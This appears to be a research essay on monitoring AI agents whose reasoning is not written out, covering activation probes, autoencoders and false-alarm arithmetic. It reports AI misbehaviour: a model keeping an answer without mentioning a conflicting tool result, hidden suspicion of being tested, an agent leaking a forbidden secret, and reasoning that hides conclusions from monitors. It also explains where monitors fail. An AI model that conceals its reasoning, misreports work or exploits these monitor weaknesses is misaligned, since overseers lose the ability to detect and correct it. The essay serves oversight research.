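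A twofold increase in depth may also be significant. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. At the usual rate of growth, depth takes more than three years to double. The benefit depends on the problem. A model that has to apply updates one at a time can apply twice as many with twice the depth. If it can combine updates in pairs, doubling the number of rounds squares the number of updates it can handle, for example from a thousand to a million.

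A model can also get better at reasoning silently without any change in depth. It may learn to do in one pass what used to take several written steps, as the small models did when they learned to combine swaps. Engels and colleagues note that models do more reasoning in their activations as they get larger, even with the ordinary design. If this kind of growth is the main cause of the loss of readable reasoning, a promise to keep depth low would slow that loss but not stop it.

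OpenAI doesn't dispute that Astra is harder to monitor. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes at length, reports that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear, but they think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it. That reading seems fair, though outsiders can't confirm the cause while the design is secret. Publishing the depth for a whole answer, calculated by known rules, would help more than further argument about the word "recurrent".

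### From mathematics to a changing environment

Much of the evidence on how much a model can track without writing comes from mathematics problems, which make different demands from a task like the migration. A mathematics problem states everything relevant in a few lines, and the difficulty is in the long chain of steps that follows. The migration takes very few steps, but the agent has to notice the one line that matters. An agent could therefore do 40 minutes of mathematics without writing anything down and still miss that line.

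Astra also improved a lot on the Redwood tests that are closer to state tracking, so the gain extends beyond mathematics. These tests include lookups in which each answer determines where to look next, and the Sally-Anne test, in which the model must predict where a character will look for an object moved while the character was away. But these are still short questions in which the model is told what to work out.

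The comparison with hours of work can also overstate how much an agent must work out silently. An agent on a ten-hour task writes commands and reads the results throughout, so it only has to work out silently the facts it needs for the next command. A person looking at the right line can usually do this in seconds, so even GPT-5.5's three minutes would be enough. On routine work, frontier models therefore probably stopped needing to write down their view of the situation some time before Astra, though they may still do it out of habit.

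The need for accuracy is a better reason to expect agents to write some things down. The horizons are for a 50% success rate, and an agent that misjudged its situation half the time would be useless. Under the constant-hazard rule, Astra's horizon of 15 to 40 minutes at 50% success falls to 13 to 35 seconds at 99%. That rule is probably too generous here, so these figures are only a rough guide. They suggest that models can reliably track simple facts without writing, but not yet anything that takes a person a minute to work out, such as which of several renamed tables holds the current data.

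No test described here directly checks how much a frontier model can track without writing. Rezaee and colleagues stopped at ten updates and used models that are now old. In the file-lock experiment, where switching off reasoning greatly hurt performance, the models had at most 14 billion parameters. A direct test would block a frontier model's reasoning and have it follow hundreds of changes, with long stretches of irrelevant tool output between them and some updates that depend on earlier ones. If the model stayed accurate, a monitor could no longer treat the absence of written tracking as a sign that the agent had lost track of the state.

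## Whether a monitor can read the state from activations

If the migration agent works out that customers_tmp is live but doesn't write this down, its belief exists only as a pattern in its activations. How much a probe can reveal about that pattern depends on how researchers build and test the probe.

### Building a probe for one lock

Jin and Rinard (2024) warn in *Latent Causal Probing* that probing experiments remain hard to design and interpret. A careful probing experiment for the lock on gamma.log would have five steps.

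1. Record. A script writes several thousand random histories of toggles, so the researcher knows the true lock at the end of each. The researcher runs the model on every history and saves its activations at one layer and one token, such as the last token before the command.
2. Train. The probe multiplies each number in the saved activations h (2,560 of them for Gemma 3 4B) by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and converts the sum to a probability: P(locked) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)). Training adjusts the weights w and the constant until the probabilities fit the known locks.
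3. Test on unseen histories. A probe with 2,560 weights and a constant can generally fit any labels on up to 2,561 examples, even random ones, so its accuracy on the training data proves nothing. The test should include files whose last written value is out of date. Otherwise a probe that only detects the word "locked" in the prompt would pass.
4. Compare with a control task, a check that John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019. The researcher gives every file name a label chosen by coin flip and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The model has no reason to represent these labels, so the probe can get them right only by memorising names. If it scores 95% on the locks and 60% on the control, the difference of 35 points is its *selectivity*.
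5. Intervene. The researcher shifts the activations along the direction w until the probe's output changes from "unlocked" to "locked", then watches whether the agent stops trying to move the file. An equal shift in a random direction should not have this effect.

The researcher also has to choose which token's activations to probe. Li, Nye and Andreas, in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), probed models that had read about coloured liquids in beakers. The text opened by describing each beaker in eight tokens, and the probe for the third beaker averaged the activations of tokens 16 to 23, counting from zero. This could work because the encoders of BART and T5, the models they used, process text in both directions, so activations at the opening can reflect later events. In today's agents, the activations at the opening list of locks never reflect a later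 toggle, so the researcher has to look elsewhere for the current state.

### When the state is there to read

The state may not be anywhere in the activations until the model has to use it. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models a description of seven boxes and their contents, then instructions to put in, remove or move objects, and finally an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". They trained one set of probes on the activations at the last token to identify which box each object was in, and another to identify whether each object was in the box named in the unfinished sentence.

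For CodeLlama-13B, an older open model, the probes for the whole set of boxes were right less than 30% of the time on objects mentioned in the text, where chance was about 12%. The probes for the queried box reached nearly 90%, where chance was about 50%. The team also looked for the boxes' updated contents at the phrases describing each change and did not find them. They conclude that the model collects the relevant information once the question becomes clear, rather than updating a representation of the boxes as it reads.

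The method also produced errors, because when an object left a box, the model attached a tag that suppressed the object's name in general, not just for that box. Tang and colleagues used this to predict mistakes that earlier tests had missed, and partly fixed them by cancelling the tag. The small models that learned to combine swaps in pairs behaved differently, perhaps because every instruction in the box task names the object it affects, so the model can copy the answer from the text.

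If agents work the same way, a monitor that probes the migration agent at step 300 may find nothing about the status of customers_tmp, even though the agent could work it out at once. An empty reading would not mean the agent had lost track. The best time to probe is when the agent writes the delete command, because it needs the fact then. But Tang and colleagues used linear probes on single tokens, which could miss a state spread over many tokens.

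### Matching names to properties

When a database has many tables, knowing that the agent is representing "live" and "temporary" doesn't help much without knowing which table each word applies to. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) addresses this by decoding whole statements. From a text saying that Alice lives in Laos and Bob lives in Peru, the method should recover LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and LivesIn(Bob, Peru).

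The method first uses a separate probe for each category: names, countries, foods and occupations. At each token, a probe either outputs one value, such as Laos, or indicates that no value is present. Fifty names and fifty countries can form 2,500 statements, but the probes need only 100 directions, one per name or country.

The second part decides who lives where. Earlier work had found that the activation for a name is roughly the sum of two vectors, one for the name itself and one that marks what it belongs with:

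activation(Alice) = content(Alice) + binding(first pair)

The activation for Laos contains a matching mark. To locate these marks, Feng and colleagues erased the difference between the two pairs, which left the model no better than chance at choosing between Laos and Peru. They then calculated which small changes to the activations for a name and a country, made together, would raise the probability of the right answer. Fifty of the 5,120 dimensions held enough of the marks to match names with countries. For each country the probes detect, the method picks the name with the most similar mark.

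They also did the intervention step, swapping the contents of those fifty dimensions between two names, and the model answered as if the two people had swapped countries. Doing the same with random sets of dimensions did not swap the answers cleanly. This is good evidence that the model uses these marks when it answers.

The team trained the probes on simple English templates and also tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. The model was Tulu-2-13B, and each text stated six facts about two people. The table compares using the probes with asking the model directly. "All six" is the share of texts for which a method recovered exactly the six true statements. "Overlap" is the number of true statements recovered divided by the number of statements that were either recovered or true. If a method recovers five of the six true statements and one false one, its overlap is 5/7, or 0.71.

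| Text | Asking: all six | Probes: all six | Asking: overlap | Probes: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Stories | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates, told to answer the opposite | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Stories, told to answer the opposite | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish, after training to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.68 |

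When nothing pushed the model to answer falsely, asking it worked at least as well as probing its activations. When an instruction or hidden training made its answers false, the probes still recovered most of what was in the text. The probes showed less gender bias than the model's answers about people in stereotyped jobs, but they were still biased, which suggests that some of the bias enters when the model represents the situation.

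A monitor with the transcript could have read these facts there. The probes add evidence that the model represented them. If probes recovered "the website uses customers_tmp" as the agent deleted customers_tmp, ignorance would be a much less likely explanation for the deletion. But the facts in the test never changed, and even so, the method had trouble distinguishing the second person from the third when a text described three people.

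### Answers that come before the text

A text monitor can also be late. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how early they could predict a reasoning model's answers to multiple-choice questions. They used DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and the harder ones from GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions.

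They cut off the reasoning at many points and made three predictions at each. The first came from a probe. The second came from forcing the model to answer immediately. For the third, a separate language model read the text so far and reported which answer, if any, it had indicated.

On the easier questions, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start, while the text monitor caught up much later. On the harder ones, all three began near chance and generally improved together. The team measured the mismatch by comparing how fast each method's accuracy rose during the reasoning. A mismatch of zero means the text revealed the answer at the same rate as the model settled on it.

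| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, easier | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, harder | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, easier | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, harder | 0.227 | 0.185 |

DeepSeek-R1 fits the necessity argument very well, since its text and its internal answer developed together on hard questions. With gpt-oss-120b, the text and the internal answer still differed moderately, even on hard questions.

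In 215 of 522 easier questions, the probe gave R1's eventual answer at least 90% probability at every step. The text still went through the options as though the answer were undecided, which Boppana and colleagues call *performative* reasoning. Stopping R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on the easier questions and kept 97% of the original accuracy. Backtracking and sudden realisations were about half as common per step in the confident responses as in the others, so they seem to reflect real uncertainty.

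The comparison is somewhat unfair to text monitors, because the team told theirs not to solve the questions itself, and a capable reader could often guess the answer to an easy question before the model wrote anything. The result is still relevant to the migration, where the status of customers_tmp is easy to infer from one line. The agent could infer it immediately and then write several paragraphs that don't reveal its conclusion to a monitor.

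Linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance. The successful probes used a learned weighting to combine activations from all the tokens so far. This is a reason to be cautious about concluding that a belief is missing because a simple probe failed to find it.

### Turning activations into sentences

All these probes need someone to choose the question first. A *natural language autoencoder* doesn't. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed the method at Anthropic. It uses two copies of the model under study. One receives a single activation and writes a short description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards both for making the rebuilt version h′ close to the original h:

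error = average of ‖h − h′‖²

The researchers first train both copies on summaries of ordinary text, because the descriptions could otherwise turn into gibberish. The finished versions account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

One of their cases closely resembles the belief inertia seen in household agents. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. Deception appeared in the descriptions only at the token where Claude gave the answer, so the researchers think it noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. A separate method for tracing influences inside the model also showed that the earlier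 answer outweighed the tool's result.

The descriptions can also reveal things nobody would have thought to probe for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply, which led the team to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

Some claims in the descriptions are invented. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false claims about the input at a substantial rate, and further training did not reduce that rate. General themes were more reliable than names, quotations and other details. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

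This is a serious weakness for state tracking because the details matter. A description that mentions database clean-up may be right about the theme but wrong about which table the agent thinks is temporary. A reader can check claims about the input against the transcript, but not claims about what the model believes.

The team tested those claims indirectly, by looking for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested. The descriptions showed such signs in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, Claude never voiced the suspicion in writing. The signs became more common when the researchers pushed Claude's activations towards the idea of being tested and tended to become rarer when they made the prompts more realistic. But on one test the descriptions picked up less suspicion than Claude had expressed in writing, because the team sampled only 50 tokens from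 responses thousands of tokens long. Such sparse sampling could just as easily miss a brief thought about customers_tmp.

### What a decoded fact proves

Even if a probe reads a fact accurately from an agent's activations, the agent may not have used that fact. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) notes that probes had recovered the state of the world from models reading simple procedures. Its own test examined what the models predicted next and suggested that they either lacked that state or did not use it.

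Interventions are the best reply. Feng and colleagues' swaps changed the model's answers in the expected way. A failed intervention, like Okcu and colleagues' edits in the grid world, is harder to interpret.

The evidence needed from activations depends on its purpose. A monitor can use any signal that reliably precedes bad deletions to decide whether to pause a delete command, but an investigator who wants to determine whether the agent knew that the website would go down needs evidence that this fact was available to the part of the computation that chose the command.

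The training labels cause a further difficulty, as they did in the strategic games. A probe trained on the true state may identify that state even when the agent has not. If the agent misread the engineer's change, the probe could still indicate that the table is live, and the overseer would wrongly conclude that the agent knew. To train a probe for beliefs, researchers need cases in which the agent was wrong and there is independent evidence of what it thought. A capable agent produces few such cases.

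Simulated data also may not match real work. When Feng and colleagues moved from templates to stories containing the same facts, the share of texts that the probes decoded perfectly fell from 97% to 55%. A real migration would differ from its simulation far more than those stories differed from the templates.

### False alarms in a long run

A small error rate adds up over a long task, just as it does for the agent. If a probe wrongly flags each harmless step with probability f, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

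P(false alarm) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f at 1% and 200 steps, that is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

| False alarms per step | 50 steps | 200 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 87% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |

To flag only one in twenty harmless 200-step runs, the probe could be wrong on at most about one step in 3,900.

Real errors are not independent. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured them in a test where one AI agent repeatedly asks a second for a secret, such as an access token, that the second agent's operator has told it never to share. The second agent, Qwen3-32B, sometimes refuses for several rounds and then gives in. A probe checks its activations before each reply. At a threshold that flagged 5% of calls in harmless control runs, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaks.

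Runs in which the agent never gave in had a median of 23 calls. If the probe wrongly flagged 5% of calls independently, it would flag 69% of such runs at least once. It actually flagged 59%, because its false alarms tended to fall in the same runs. When Raghav raised the threshold until about one in twenty of these runs had a flag, the probe caught only 10 of 38 leaking runs.

Serious failures are rare, which makes this problem worse. Suppose one migration in a thousand is about to delete live data, and a probe performs as this one did at the strict threshold, catching 26% of bad runs and flagging 5% of harmless ones. The probe would raise about 190 false alarms for every correct one.

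A monitor can set its threshold on whole runs. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains why limits on each step are not enough. If two checks each pass 98% of successful runs, between 96% and 98% will pass both, depending on whether the checks stop the same runs. Ruan, Huang and colleagues used probes to stop small agents that were likely to fail, and tuned the checks together so that a chosen share of successful runs would pass all of them.

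They also calculate how many good runs a guarantee needs. If the true share of good runs that pass without a flag is p, the chance that n of them all pass is pⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives p = 0.05^(1/n), so if n good runs all pass, we can say with 95% confidence that at least this share of good runs will pass. It takes about 149 runs to support a share of 98% and 299 to support 99%. These must be new runs that were not used to train the probe. When Raghav chose the strict threshold on the probe's training runs, it flagged 29% of refusing runs in the test instead of 5%.

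A monitor can also check only the irreversible commands. If the migration has three, a 1% error rate per check produces a false alarm in about 3% of harmless runs. Waiting for these commands may lose little, because the probe in Raghav's experiment was much more accurate for the current call than for later ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.96 for whether the current call would leak the secret, 0.75 for whether the next one would, and 0.53 for whether the run would ever contain a leak. This approach requires a program that can recognise irreversible commands, and it would miss damage done through many small changes.

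The third option is to make each alarm less disruptive. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, a 200-step run has two false alarms on average. That is unacceptable if each one stops the migration, but it hardly matters if each one triggers an automatic check of the website's settings. The follow-up check needs new information. When Raghav required a text monitor or classifier to agree with the probe before stopping a run, the best combination caught 9 leaking runs, one fewer than the probe alone. The settings would also show whether a disclosure is permitted, which a probe like this cannot determine. It flagged nearly every disclosure that came right after the agent had read the secret, including permitted ones, so it mostly detected that a disclosure was coming.

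### Overseers without access to activations

For a closed model, the developer could run these checks and report the results, but the customer would have to trust the developer's probes and thresholds.

Raghav's results suggest that a text classifier could partly substitute for reading activations. A simple classifier that used only the words in the latest message scored 0.96 on the test runs, against 0.98 for the probe trained on the same labelled calls. A commercial text monitor without that training scored 0.75. Most of the probe's advantage over the commercial monitor therefore came from labelled examples, which a customer could collect from its own logs. However, all six scenarios followed one template, so the wording before a leak may have been unusually easy to learn.

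Ruan and colleagues found that activations predicted failure clearly better than behaviour did, especially in the first round. But their behavioural monitor used only a few simple measures, such as output length, the model's confidence in its words and the number of error messages. It did not use the content of what the agent wrote, so the result doesn't contradict Raghav's.

A text classifier could learn that agents often delete the wrong table after a line like the engineer's. But it would give the same score to an agent that missed the line and one that understood it if their transcripts were identical up to that point.
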